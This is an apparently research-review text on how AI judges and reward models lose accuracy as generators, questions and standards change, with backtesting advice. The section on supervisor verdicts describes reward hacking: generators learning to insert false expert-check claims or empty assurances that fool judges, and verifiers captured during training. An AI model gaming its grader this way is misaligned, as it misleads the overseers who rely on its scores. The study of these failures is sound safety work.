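$$\text{RefreshAdvantage} = \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

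$$\text{BackCompatibility} = \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

FutureProof is negative if an old judge does worse on newer answers. RefreshAdvantage is the gain from retraining on those answers, and BackCompatibility shows whether the retrained judge can still grade the old ones. The raw accuracies below count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

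| Judge and training | Old judge, weak answers | Old judge, strong answers | Retrained judge, strong answers | Retrained judge, weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% | 44.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% | 42.6% |
| Ministral-8B, DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% | 57.2% |
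| Ministral-8B, both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% | 58.8% |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% | 45.9% |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-24B, both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% | 68.5% |

FutureProof was negative in all nine cases, with falls of 0.9 to 6.2 points. With 2,500 pairs, each score has a standard error of about one point, so chance could easily explain the smallest fall but not the largest. Retraining improved every judge by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The largest gain was for Ministral-8B with both kinds of training, although the paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B with DPO. BackCompatibility ranged from −3.3 to +2.1, so a developer who replaced an old judge with a retrained one would usually lose little on older answers.

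A negative FutureProof may mean that a judge is out of date, or that strong generators' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. Even the base models, which had no training as judges, scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong answers. The retrained judges help to separate the two explanations, like the second judge in the invented company's test. Mistral-24B with both kinds of training fell from 71.4% on weak answers to 65.2% on strong ones, where its retrained version scored 71.1%, so being out of date explains almost the whole fall. Llama-3.1-8B with SFT fell from 46.1% to 41.9%, but its retrained version reached only 42.2%, so almost the whole fall remained after retraining. For the six judges whose training included DPO, the retrained judge's score on strong answers was never more than 0.3 points below the old judge's score on weak ones, so at least for them, newer training data made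 up for the harder answers.

Accuracy fell less on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. The six judges that Singh and colleagues trained on it lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong answers, and retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points. A figure from mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how fast a judge will lose accuracy in another field.

### Judging new questions

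To measure the effect of new questions, Singh and colleagues kept the generators the same and compared questions the judge had seen in training, with fresh answers, against questions it had not seen:

$$\text{QuestionGen}_{\text{weak}} = \text{Acc}_{\text{weak, unseen}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak, seen}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

They calculated the same difference for judges trained and tested on strong answers. In mathematics, 17 of the 18 differences were negative, the largest a fall of 10.2 points, and the other was a gain of 0.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, all the judges did worse on unseen questions, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

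The effects of new questions and stronger generators can add up. Mistral-24B, with both kinds of training on weak answers, scored 76.9% on familiar questions and generators. It scored 71.4% with new questions alone, 71.9% with stronger generators alone, and 65.2% with both. A company that tested this judge on the training questions, using fresh answers from the same generators, would overestimate its accuracy on new questions and stronger answers by almost 12 points.

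Even this probably understates how much new questions can worsen a judge's performance. The unseen questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiment mainly measures how much a judge benefits from having been trained on a particular question. Its performance could drop further on a question about a subject missing from its training data, such as the one about cryptocurrency.

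### Updating an old judge

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so a developer may prefer to train the old judge a little further on new answers. Singh and colleagues tested this with the DPO judges in mathematics. They trained the judges for three passes on the weak answers, then one pass on the strong answers. The judges' accuracy on strong answers was as follows.

| Judge | Old judge | After further training | Retrained from scratch |
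|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that retraining a judge from scratch has little remaining advantage over further training. Their raw accuracies do not support this, since judges retrained from scratch still led by about four points. The small values in their chart match the further-trained judge's gain over the old judge, so a value near zero means the extra training achieved almost nothing. The comparison is also uneven because the judges retrained from scratch made three passes through the strong answers, and further training might do better with more passes.

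These results also show a weakness of FutureProof as a measure, which is that it can improve when a judge gets worse. Ministral-8B's score improved from −1.6 to −0.4 after further training, although the judge was no better on strong answers. The gap narrowed because its accuracy on weak answers fell from 56.4% to 55.3%.

Further training can also make a judge worse. DPO has a setting that controls how far a model may move from its starting point, and the table gives results for the stricter of the two values Singh and colleagues tried. With the looser value, Llama-3.1-8B improved to 38.4%, but Mistral-24B fell to 62.4% on strong answers, three points below the judge that had not been updated. A developer who updates a judge should therefore backtest it again instead of assuming that newer data made it better.

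### How well generator strength stands in for time

The experiment compares generators at two levels of ability, not across a series of dates, so it gives no monthly rate of decline. All nine generators came out between June 2024 and March 2025. For the two Mistral judges, every strong generator is newer than every weak one, but for the Llama judge the release dates overlap, because the weak generator Ministral-8B (October 2024) is newer than the strong generator Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024). Some strong generators are also much larger than the weak ones, so their answers differ for reasons other than age.

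The selection of questions may hide part of the problem. A pair needs one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator, so Singh and colleagues dropped any question that a generator got right in all 20 attempts or wrong in all 20. They then kept only the questions that appeared in both the weak and the strong sets. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out problems that only the strong generators can solve. A developer with a new generator would especially want a reliable judge for those problems.

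Mathematics also has answer keys, so the correct verdict depends on which final answer matches the key and will be the same in ten years. The experiment is good evidence that a judge can lose accuracy when only the generators change, but it cannot show what happens when standards change or when the label is a matter of taste. Nobody trained the generators to please these judges, and such training could change the answers in more damaging ways. The judges are small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones might lose less. But there is no clear trend with size, since the largest judge had both the smallest and the largest fall in accuracy in mathematics.

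### Reward models on unfamiliar preferences

Many tasks have no answer key, so reward models for them have to learn from preferences. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well such models transfer from one set of preferences to another. They used weak-to-strong training, which researchers study as a model of how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small reward model, the teacher, learns from the labels in a dataset and then labels more preference pairs. A larger model, the student, learns only from the teacher's labels, in the hope that it will become more accurate than the teacher.

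Le and colleagues used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each teacher and student on only one dataset, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two in its category. The teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and the students had 8 billion.

One Llama student learned from the HelpSteer3 dataset. It got 75.7% of the held-out HelpSteer3 pairs right, compared with 74.0% for its teacher. On Anthropic Helpful, another helpfulness dataset, it scored 54.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Part of this drop reflects harder or noisier labels, since a model of the same size trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored only 72.6% there.

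A student's gain over its teacher on the familiar dataset was a poor guide to its gain on other datasets. Two students in the Llama family each beat their teachers by 1.7 points on familiar data. On new datasets, one beat its teacher by 1.5 points on Anthropic Helpful and the other by 5.8 on HelpSteer3. A student in the Qwen family gained only 0.5 points on familiar data but more than five on both of the other datasets. With the simplest training method, students did better than their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on unfamiliar datasets, including five of the six tests of students that had done worse than their teachers on familiar data. So the larger students usually outperformed their smaller teachers on unfamiliar data, but a good result on familiar data did not show by how much, or whether the student would be accurate enough to use.

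Testing on familiar data could also lead a developer to choose the wrong training method. Le and colleagues tried a version of the training method that encourages the student to make confident predictions. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, this version lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 75.7% to 71.9% but raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.0%. A developer who compared the two methods on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs would have picked the one that transferred less well to Anthropic Helpful.

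Most of the losses came from training on a different dataset, not from the weak teacher. On average, students with the simplest training scored 6.37 points lower on an unfamiliar dataset than a model of the same size trained on that dataset's own labels. Le and colleagues split this difference into two parts. A model trained on the original labels of the student's home dataset, with no weak teacher, was already 5.22 points behind, and learning from the teacher's labels added the other 1.15. Their method, which discourages the student from moving too far from its pretrained internal representations, cut the 1.15 to 0.23. It did not change the 5.22 points, which do not depend on the student.

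These datasets come from different sources, and the researchers did not arrange them by date. The prompts, answers and labelling rules all change at once. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 56 in Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 has graded preferences from several people, while UltraFeedback, the remaining helpfulness dataset, takes them from GPT-4's evaluations. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which difference caused the losses. The study is a reasonable guide to what could happen if a company suddenly changed its users and annotation rules, but ordinary drift over one year would probably be milder.

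### When the correct verdict changes

Suppose a company has 1,000 pairs of legal answers that lawyers labelled in 2019. By 2022, the law has changed for 100 of them, and nobody has updated the labels. The company uses the pairs to compare two AI judges, one up to date with the law and one outdated, for use on new disputes. Both are right on 90% of the 900 unaffected pairs. On the other 100, the up-to-date judge gives the correct verdict under 2022 law 90 times, and the outdated judge does so only ten times.

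The up-to-date judge gets 810 of the unaffected pairs right but matches only ten of the old labels on the rest, for a score of 82%. The outdated judge matches 90 of those labels and scores 90%. Under the law of 2022, their real accuracies are the other way round. If $s$ is the share of pairs whose correct verdict has reversed, and $b$ is a judge's accuracy on them by the current standard, the old labels change its score by

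$$s(1-2b)$$

This lowers the up-to-date judge's score by eight points and raises the outdated judge's by the same amount. Random errors in 100 of the labels would have lowered both scores, to about 82% and 76%, but the better judge would still have scored higher. Collecting more pairs with the same outdated labels would only make the company more confident in the wrong judge.

A time split alone does not ensure that later labels follow a later standard. A lawyer who labels pairs in 2022 from a guide written in 2019 produces recent labels that follow the older standard. The tester has to record each label's date and the version of the standard it follows.

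Courts generally apply the law that was in force when the events happened, so a court ruling in 2023 on a guarantee given in 2016 may have to use a law that has since been replaced. Some new provisions do cover earlier events, for example to fill a gap in the old law. Old and new standards can therefore both be in use for years, so applying the newest standard to everything is also wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested whether models can tell which law applies. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the Civil Code and half under the laws it replaced. A model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that applied. Its score was the number of provisions it named correctly, in the right version, divided by the number that either it or the court named. The researchers drew 100 cases of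 each kind at a time and repeated this four times.

All nine models in the main test scored above 0.70 on new-law cases and below 0.25 on old-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 and 0.01, respectively. Most errors came from applying the Civil Code where an earlier law governed. Several newer models did better on old-law cases, but the gap remained. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 0.68 and 0.41, respectively, at its medium reasoning setting.

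Lack of knowledge does not seem to be the main reason. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a single provision and asked which of two laws it came from, the models were right at least 88% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of questions about the rules for choosing between old and new law. A short reminder to consider when the events happened raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from 0.14 to 0.47, even though it did not mention any rule.

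The models in this study answered questions and did not grade answers, so their scores don't estimate a judge's accuracy. But a judge with the same habit would reject correct answers based on older law, and a backtest with only new-law cases would not reveal this. The backtest needs cases under both laws, with a separate score for each.

Preferences usually change without an announced date. A company may rewrite its annotation guide, or its annotators may gradually come to dislike long answers. To detect such changes, researchers can have current annotators relabel a sample of old pairs without seeing the old labels. If they disagree with the old labels much more often than they disagree with one another, the standard has probably changed, and the old pairs are no longer a fair test.

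### Whether judges notice that a standard is out of date

A judge may also have to recognise that an answer relies on a rule or document that has been replaced. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested four judges on this using internet technical standards. The publisher keeps an exact record of which document replaced which, so the researchers did not need annotators. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the replaced document. The judges saw the dates, titles and summaries of both documents, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement.

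When the judges also had a line from the correct record, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught them all. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
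|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

With the incomplete record, every judge caught fewer outdated citations than it had from the documents alone, and passed most of the rest without comment. Results were similar when the researchers deleted a different random half. A warning that the record might omit replacements restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms about documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. GPT-5.5 raised none of these false alarms with the incomplete record alone, and eight in 48 cases with the warning added.

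Shah and colleagues do not know why the judges behaved this way. Trusting an official-looking record is often sensible. Their results cover one kind of document and 36 different deleted replacements, so the exact numbers could differ elsewhere. Contracts and regulations may be harder, because their replacements often look less like the originals than in this collection.

The researchers also included answers that correctly cited an old document for a date before its replacement existed. The four judges accepted nearly all of these. In an earlier trial, a fifth model, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 that were correct for their date, so it was objecting to almost any old document. It would have scored about as well as the best judges on a backtest that contained only outdated citations.

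Real records tend to lag behind recent changes, so hindsight can inflate a backtest in another way. Suppose a tester checks how a judge would have handled last year's cases and gives it today's record of which rules have changed. If last year's changes were added to that record months after they took effect, the judge would catch errors in the backtest that it would have missed at the time. As with web pages, the tester needs a copy of the record saved at the time of each case.

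## When the supervisor's verdicts change what it has to judge

The answers in Singh and colleagues' experiments, like those in most backtests, did not depend on the judges that graded them. When a developer trains a generator on a supervisor's scores, the generator's answers do depend on the supervisor. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores rise without the answers getting better.

### How rare errors become common

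In a typical training method, one round of the loop goes as follows:

1. The generator writes several answers to the same question.
2. The supervisor scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It adjusts the generator so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.
5. The adjusted generator writes the next batch, and the supervisor scores that.

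If a reward model scores every answer in a group two points too high, the error cancels out in the third step. But if it gives a high score to one bad answer, similar answers become more likely, and the reward model will have more of them to grade in the next round.

Suppose a generator gets 60% of its answers right. Another 39% contain ordinary mistakes, and the last 1% are wrong answers that begin by claiming that an expert has checked them. A reward model gives correct answers 2 points, ordinary mistakes 0, and answers with the false claim 4. Given one correct answer and one wrong answer, it scores the correct one higher 97.5% of the time, because only one wrong answer in 40 contains the claim.

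Developers often train a generator to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this training is

$$p_k(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} p_0(y')\,e^{k\,r(y')}}$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its score, and $k$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. For the invented generator, this gives the following results.

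| $k$ | Correct answers | Wrong answers with the false claim | Average score | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 60% | 1% | 1.2 | 97.5% |
| 1 | 83% | 10% | 2.1 | 42% |
| 2 | 52% | 47% | 2.9 | 1% |
| 3 | 13% | 87% | 3.7 | under 0.1% |

The average score rises throughout. The share of correct answers rises at first, because the reward model is right about most answers, and then collapses. The reward model's accuracy on new pairs falls even while the generator is improving. At $k=1$, the generator makes far fewer mistakes than before, but the reward model scores most of the remaining ones highly.

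The backtest did not reveal this, because the figure would be 97.5% whether the errors were scattered or all had one cause. Scattered errors would have done much less harm, since a generator cannot easily learn to reproduce them.

Choosing among finished answers has the same effect, but milder. If the original generator writes 16 answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, it picks an answer with the false claim whenever the group contains one. This happens about 15% of the time, although only 1% of the answers contain the claim. A supervisor that only approves or rejects single answers has no such effect until somebody adjusts the generator to get more approvals.

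### A verifier with a constant test score

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured how a supervisor's accuracy changes during training. They studied image generators that can also interpret images, so the same model can act as its own supervisor, or verifier, by scoring how well an image matches the prompt.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers froze the verifier, the copy of the model that scored the generator's images, so training changed only the generator. They trained it for 2,000 steps, with 12 images per step, and repeated the training with five random seeds. Three separate models that predict which images people prefer scored the results but were not used in training.

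The median rank correlation between the verifier's scores and the panel's, which would be 1 if they ranked the images identically, fell from 0.76 at the start of training to 0.18 at the end. Before training, the researchers had also prepared 300 prompts, each with one image that matched it and one that did not. The frozen verifier scored the matching image higher with probability 0.812 at every checkpoint, because neither the verifier nor these images had changed. For the same reason, repeating an ordinary backtest on old answers would not have revealed the decline.

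A rank correlation can also fall because the images become more alike in quality, which makes them harder to rank. But other measurements suggest that the images really did match their prompts less well. The generator's score on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images contain what the prompt asked for, fell by 7.6 points out of 100. For 100 prompts, three people also compared images from before and after training, without knowing which were which. When they had a preference, they chose the original generator's image as the better match 68% of the time, but they had no clear preference on visual quality. The new images looked normal but had the wrong content, such as a van where the prompt asked for a truck. By the researchers' measure, they were within the original generator's usual range, so a filter for unusual images would probably have missed them.

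When the verifier shared its trainable weights with the generator, training changed both. The GenEval score fell by 9.4 points, and the verifier's result on the 300 prompts fell from 0.812 to 0.630. Repeating a backtest would have detected the decline, because the verifier itself had become worse.

Chen and Pan then tried refreshing the frozen verifier over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, they updated it on the generator's latest images, using the verifier's own labels. In the round after the first refresh, its median agreement with the panel peaked at 0.50, and in the round after the fourth it peaked at only 0.19. Agreement also fell again within every round. These results, from three seeds, are evidence against refreshing a supervisor on its own labels. They do not contradict the gains that Singh and colleagues got by retraining judges with an answer key.

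Outside scores helped much more. In another experiment, the verifier changed with the generator for 250 steps and was then frozen. With no outside scores, the GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9. When the panel's score replaced the verifier's for one image in 16, GenEval rose to 54.4. When the panel scored every image, GenEval reached only 51.5, although the panel's own scores rose far more. The generator had probably begun to exploit the panel's weaknesses, so an outside model's scores can also become unreliable over time.

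### More accurate judges can train worse generators

A developer choosing among several judges would naturally train with the one that did best in a backtest. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether this works for creative writing. They built "answer-only" judges, which were trained to imitate labelled verdicts and name the better of two stories directly. They also built "thinking" judges, which were trained on whether their final verdict was right and write out their reasoning before giving it. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the thinking judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories written by people.

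Each judge then trained a generator. The generator wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and training made the generator more likely to write stories like it. A larger judge, called Gold, compared the trained generators' stories and gave each generator a rating on the Elo scale used in chess.

In seven of eight matched comparisons, the less accurate answer-only judge trained the generator with the higher peak rating. The average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of head-to-head comparisons on the usual scale. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in five of the eight, but these intervals do not account for variation between repeated training runs.

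Accuracy could also mislead a developer choosing between versions of one judge. A thinking judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps of judge training and 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version trained a better generator. In another comparison, Raychev and colleagues trained one generator with a thinking judge that was about 83% accurate and another with that judge's base model, which had no judge training and was 60% accurate. The first generator's rating reached 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the second's was 542. Which judge looks better therefore depends on when generator training stops.

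The decline began sooner with larger generators. With the same thinking judge, the two smallest generators peaked near the end of the 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter generator peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter generator at about step 130. Larger generators may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the researchers say their results do not establish this.

All these ratings come from Gold, which was trained on Reddit votes on stories. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs, but those stories were written by people, not by generators trained to score well with a judge. Gold is also an answer-only judge and labeled the training data for the smaller ones, so it may share some of the answer-only judges' preferences. A different large model compared 80 pairs of stories and chose the answer-only side 42 times, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of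 the stories from the generator trained by an answer-only judge began with the same line, despite their high ratings. The study is therefore weak evidence that answer-only judges lead to better stories, though it is good evidence that a ranking on fixed answers may not hold after training.

### A judge that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, report a much better result for a judge made by their own company, FuturixAI. The judge reads a solution to a math problem and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. It is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are correct.

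The researchers calibrated the judge once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze it. They used its probabilities to train a small generator for 100 steps, with 256 answers per step, and checked all 25,600 answers against an answer key that the judge never saw. The judge's calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074. A judge built on the same base model, but with an ordinary method of reading off its probabilities, had an error of 0.141.

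There was no sign of reward hacking. The judge's average score was four to six percentage points below the generator's true accuracy throughout the run. If the generator had been learning to exploit the judge, the judge's scores would probably have risen above the generator's accuracy.

The generator's accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems also rose, from 72.2% to 76.8%. A generator trained with the answer key reached 76.9%, and one trained with random rewards reached only 72.8%, so the gain came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training procedure alone.

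Calibration was worse when the researchers trained only on problems that the generator usually got wrong. The judge's average probability was 28%, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10% throughout, so the generator does not seem to have caused the overconfidence. The more likely cause is that these problems were harder than the ones used for calibration.

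The main comparison used one random seed, one generator and one subject. It shows that a supervisor's reliability can carry over to judging a generator that is learning from its verdicts, at least for 100 steps.

### Why the results differ

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, found both outcomes in one setup. They also used mathematics with an answer key, but at primary-school level. A 4-billion-parameter generator graded its own answers, and its reward depended on the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. Its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching a generator trained with the answer key.

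The researchers then continued the training well past that point. The rewards kept rising while accuracy collapsed, as in the invented example. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer was the only logical one. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not help, because the generator found phrases that worked on most of them. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

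| Study | Task | Supervisor and generator | Length of training | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Pan | Images that match a prompt | Same model, 3.9 billion parameters | 2,000 steps | Three preference models, benchmarks, human ratings |
| Raychev and colleagues | Stories | Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion, generators of 0.6 to 8 billion | About 460 steps | A judge trained on Reddit votes |
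| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Mathematics | Judge of 26 billion, generator of 1.7 billion | 100 steps | Answer key |
| Rentschler and Roberts | Primary-school mathematics | Same model, 4 billion; separate evaluators in some runs | Well past peak accuracy | Answer key |

The collapse that Rentschler and Roberts observed is the clearest evidence that the length of training matters, because the task and the model were the same before and after the collapse. If they had stopped when accuracy levelled off, they would have seen no reward hacking. Agnihotri and Kapoor stopped while accuracy was still rising, so their generator might have found a weakness with more training.

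Step counts alone are not enough to compare the two studies, however. Chen and Pan's verifier graded 24,000 images in 2,000 steps, while Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge graded 25,600 answers in 100. The studies also used different update methods, and Agnihotri and Kapoor applied a small penalty for moving away from the original generator, while Chen and Pan used no such penalty in their main experiment. Similar numbers of graded outputs may therefore have changed the two generators by very different amounts.

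Size may also explain part of the difference. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was about 15 times the size of its generator, and they acknowledge that much of the benefit could come from a strong judge teaching a weak model. Chen and Pan's verifier was the same model as its generator. Rentschler and Roberts saw accuracy collapse when a generator graded itself. Accuracy also peaked and then began to fall when either of two separate, frozen models of similar size did the grading. A developer supervising its most capable generator will usually not have a judge 15 times larger.

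The task and the source of truth are harder to separate. A final answer in mathematics is right or wrong, and an answer key has no preferences to exploit. A story can please a judge in many ways, and when Gold disagrees with a smaller judge, either could be mistaken. Some of the failures in writing and images may therefore be errors in the reference models. An answer key lets researchers see reward hacking clearly, but Rentschler and Roberts' results show that it does not prevent the hacking unless the supervisor uses the key. No study varied all these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

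### Adding optimisation to a backtest

A backtest that covers the supervisor's use in training needs answers from generators trained against that supervisor. The invented company could take its January judge, train a generator to get favorable verdicts from it, and save answers at several points during training. It would then have people label the answers or check them against an answer key, because another model might share the judge's weaknesses.

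The company should also record how far training had moved the generator when it wrote each answer. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_y p_k(y) \log \frac{p_k(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

which is zero for the original generator and grows as its behaviour changes. In the example with the false claims, $D$ is 0.4 at $k=1$, 1.7 at $k=2$ and 3.7 at $k=3$. Chen and Pan use the square root of this measure, which reached 3.5 in their experiment.

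No single value of $D$ marks the point where training becomes harmful. Raychev and colleagues trained generators with an answer-only judge and different penalties for moving away from the original generator. The weakest penalty gave a peak rating of 1,122 and the strongest gave under 400, so moving further from the original mostly helped within the range they tested. The company has to measure accuracy at several values of $D$, up to at least the amount of training it plans to do.

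The company can do all this with an old judge, but it intends to use a newer one. Testing the old judge on answers from a generator trained to score well with it shows how quickly judges of this kind can fail. Testing the new judge on the same answers shows whether it has the same weaknesses, provided the company did not train it on those answers. Even if the new judge does well, it may have other weaknesses, and the company would find those only by training a generator against it. The company can do that before relying on the judge, without waiting for future data.

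Finally, the company needs to vary lag and optimisation together. An ordinary backtest measures the judge's accuracy only on generators that nobody trained against it, which was 86% in January and 81% in December. Suppose that the January judge gets 78% of pairs right on January's questions after a generator has been trained against it to $D=4$. Adding the five-point loss from lag to the eight-point loss from optimisation would suggest 73% for a generator trained to the same $D$ on December's questions. Accuracy could be much lower, because the judge knows less about the new questions and the generator may find more ways to mislead it. To measure it, the company would have to train a generator on December's questions using the January judge.

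## How accuracy has been found to change with elapsed time

The January judge's scores of 86% and then 81% were invented to illustrate a decline, so they don't indicate how large a real one would be. Most real measurements come from models that predict text, answer questions or classify documents, and hardly any come from supervisors grading other models' answers. The curves for ordinary tasks are still useful because they show what shapes a decline can take and how changes in the test material can distort it.

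### Models trained on one year of text

Thomas and colleagues trained single-year language models on text from three large web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. Each model had 411 million parameters and was trained on about 8.2 billion tokens, so within a collection the models differed only in the year of their training text. The researchers tested every model on every year.

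Excess loss here means the difference $\Delta L(s,t)$ between a model's loss on a year's text and the loss, on the same text, of a model trained on that year. If a model trained on 2015 text has a loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and a model trained on 2020 text has a loss of 2.95 on it, the older model's excess loss is 0.15.

In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly as the years got further apart. Loss was larger when models were tested on years after their training data than on years before it. A likely reason is that people keep writing about past events, so text from 2020 still covers the events of 2015. A supervisor in use faces the harder case, because new questions and answers keep arriving after its training ends.

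Some of the change came mostly from which websites were copied, rather than from what people were writing. All three collections come from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies large parts of the web. In 2017 it began to cover many more websites, and the number of distinct sites in the collections doubled or tripled. The mix of subjects changed most sharply that year. A company could cause a similar jump in its judge's elapsed-time curve by starting to collect pairs from a new group of customers, even if its existing customers kept asking the same things.

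The models were small, and the researchers describe only one training run for each year and collection. Excess loss cannot be converted into a number of wrong verdicts. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the decline in predicting text, but a developer cannot use it to estimate how many points of accuracy a judge will lose in a year.

### Old scores as predictions of new ones

Thomas and colleagues also measured task performance on 12 dated datasets. They tested 13 open models, six of them both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The tasks included answering biomedical questions, matching court decisions to the cases they cite, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws.

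The researchers then used each model's score on one year's cases to predict its score on a later year's. For example, if a model scored 70% on cases from 2015 and 66% on cases from 2018, the prediction was off by four points. These errors grew with each extra year between the two sets of cases, up to the longest gap of eight years. Errors in predictions from monthly scores also grew with the gap, up to 48 months, and the largest errors grew most. The 90th percentile error, which one prediction in ten exceeds, rose by 2.5 points as the gap went from one month to 48.

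The lag in this experiment is the age of the test score, not the time since the model's training cutoff. For example, the court decisions date from 2006 to 2019, while the training data of Gemma 3, one of the four model families, runs to August 2024. In many of the comparisons, the model's training ended after the dates of both the older and the newer test material. The results are strong evidence that a score on old material poorly predicts performance on much newer material, but they do not show how fast a model's performance declines after its training ends.

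They also bear on how a tester should use a series of past scores. Testers usually pool all the test cases regardless of date, which Thomas and colleagues represent by the average of all earlier scores (the historical mean). They compared this with using only the latest score and with several forecasting methods. The best of these forecasting methods on the 12 datasets was Chronos-2, a general-purpose model for predicting time series. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, when predicting the next year's or month's score.

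| Prediction | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

Predicting with the latest score reduced the average error by about a third (1.1 points) for yearly predictions and a fifth (0.4 points) for monthly ones. Gains this small would not matter to a company that only needs to know whether its judge will be right about 80% of the time, but they would matter to one that has promised to stop using the judge if its accuracy falls below 80%.

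The gain was much larger on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that adds new problems over time. The researchers used published results for 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Using the latest month's score cut the error by 45.1%. With related models grouped together, the error was 8.2 points with a one-month-old score and 18.7 points with a twelve-month-old score.

Chance could explain most of the one-month error. There were about 44 problems a month on average, so the scores of a model that solves half of them would differ by about 8.5 points between two typical months even if its ability and the problems' difficulty stayed the same. But chance alone would not make the error more than double over a year. When the researchers used only 32 problems from each month, the twelve-month error was still eight points larger than the one-month error.

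Thomas and colleagues ran two further checks on LiveCodeBench that come closer to a time-split backtest. In the first, they predicted scores only for months after each model's training cutoff, and using the latest score cut the error by 49.4%. In the second, they also based the predictions only on scores from after the cutoff, and the reduction was 39.0%. So the advantage of using the latest score does not depend on models having seen the older problems in training.

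### Choosing between models

Misleading old scores may also lead a developer to choose the wrong model. In one dataset, models assign each scientific paper to one of 172 subject categories from its title. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest historical mean score in all 11 years tested, although Qwen3-32B with reasoning was the best model in ten of them. Llama had been ahead on the oldest papers, which kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it.

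This was the worst such failure that Thomas and colleagues found, but the problem was general. They repeatedly drew a shortlist from the 19 models, picked the one with the highest predicted score, and checked which did best in the following period. With yearly scores, the latest score and Chronos-2 each picked the best model more often than the historical mean did, and each roughly halved the share of choices that were more than two points worse than the best available.

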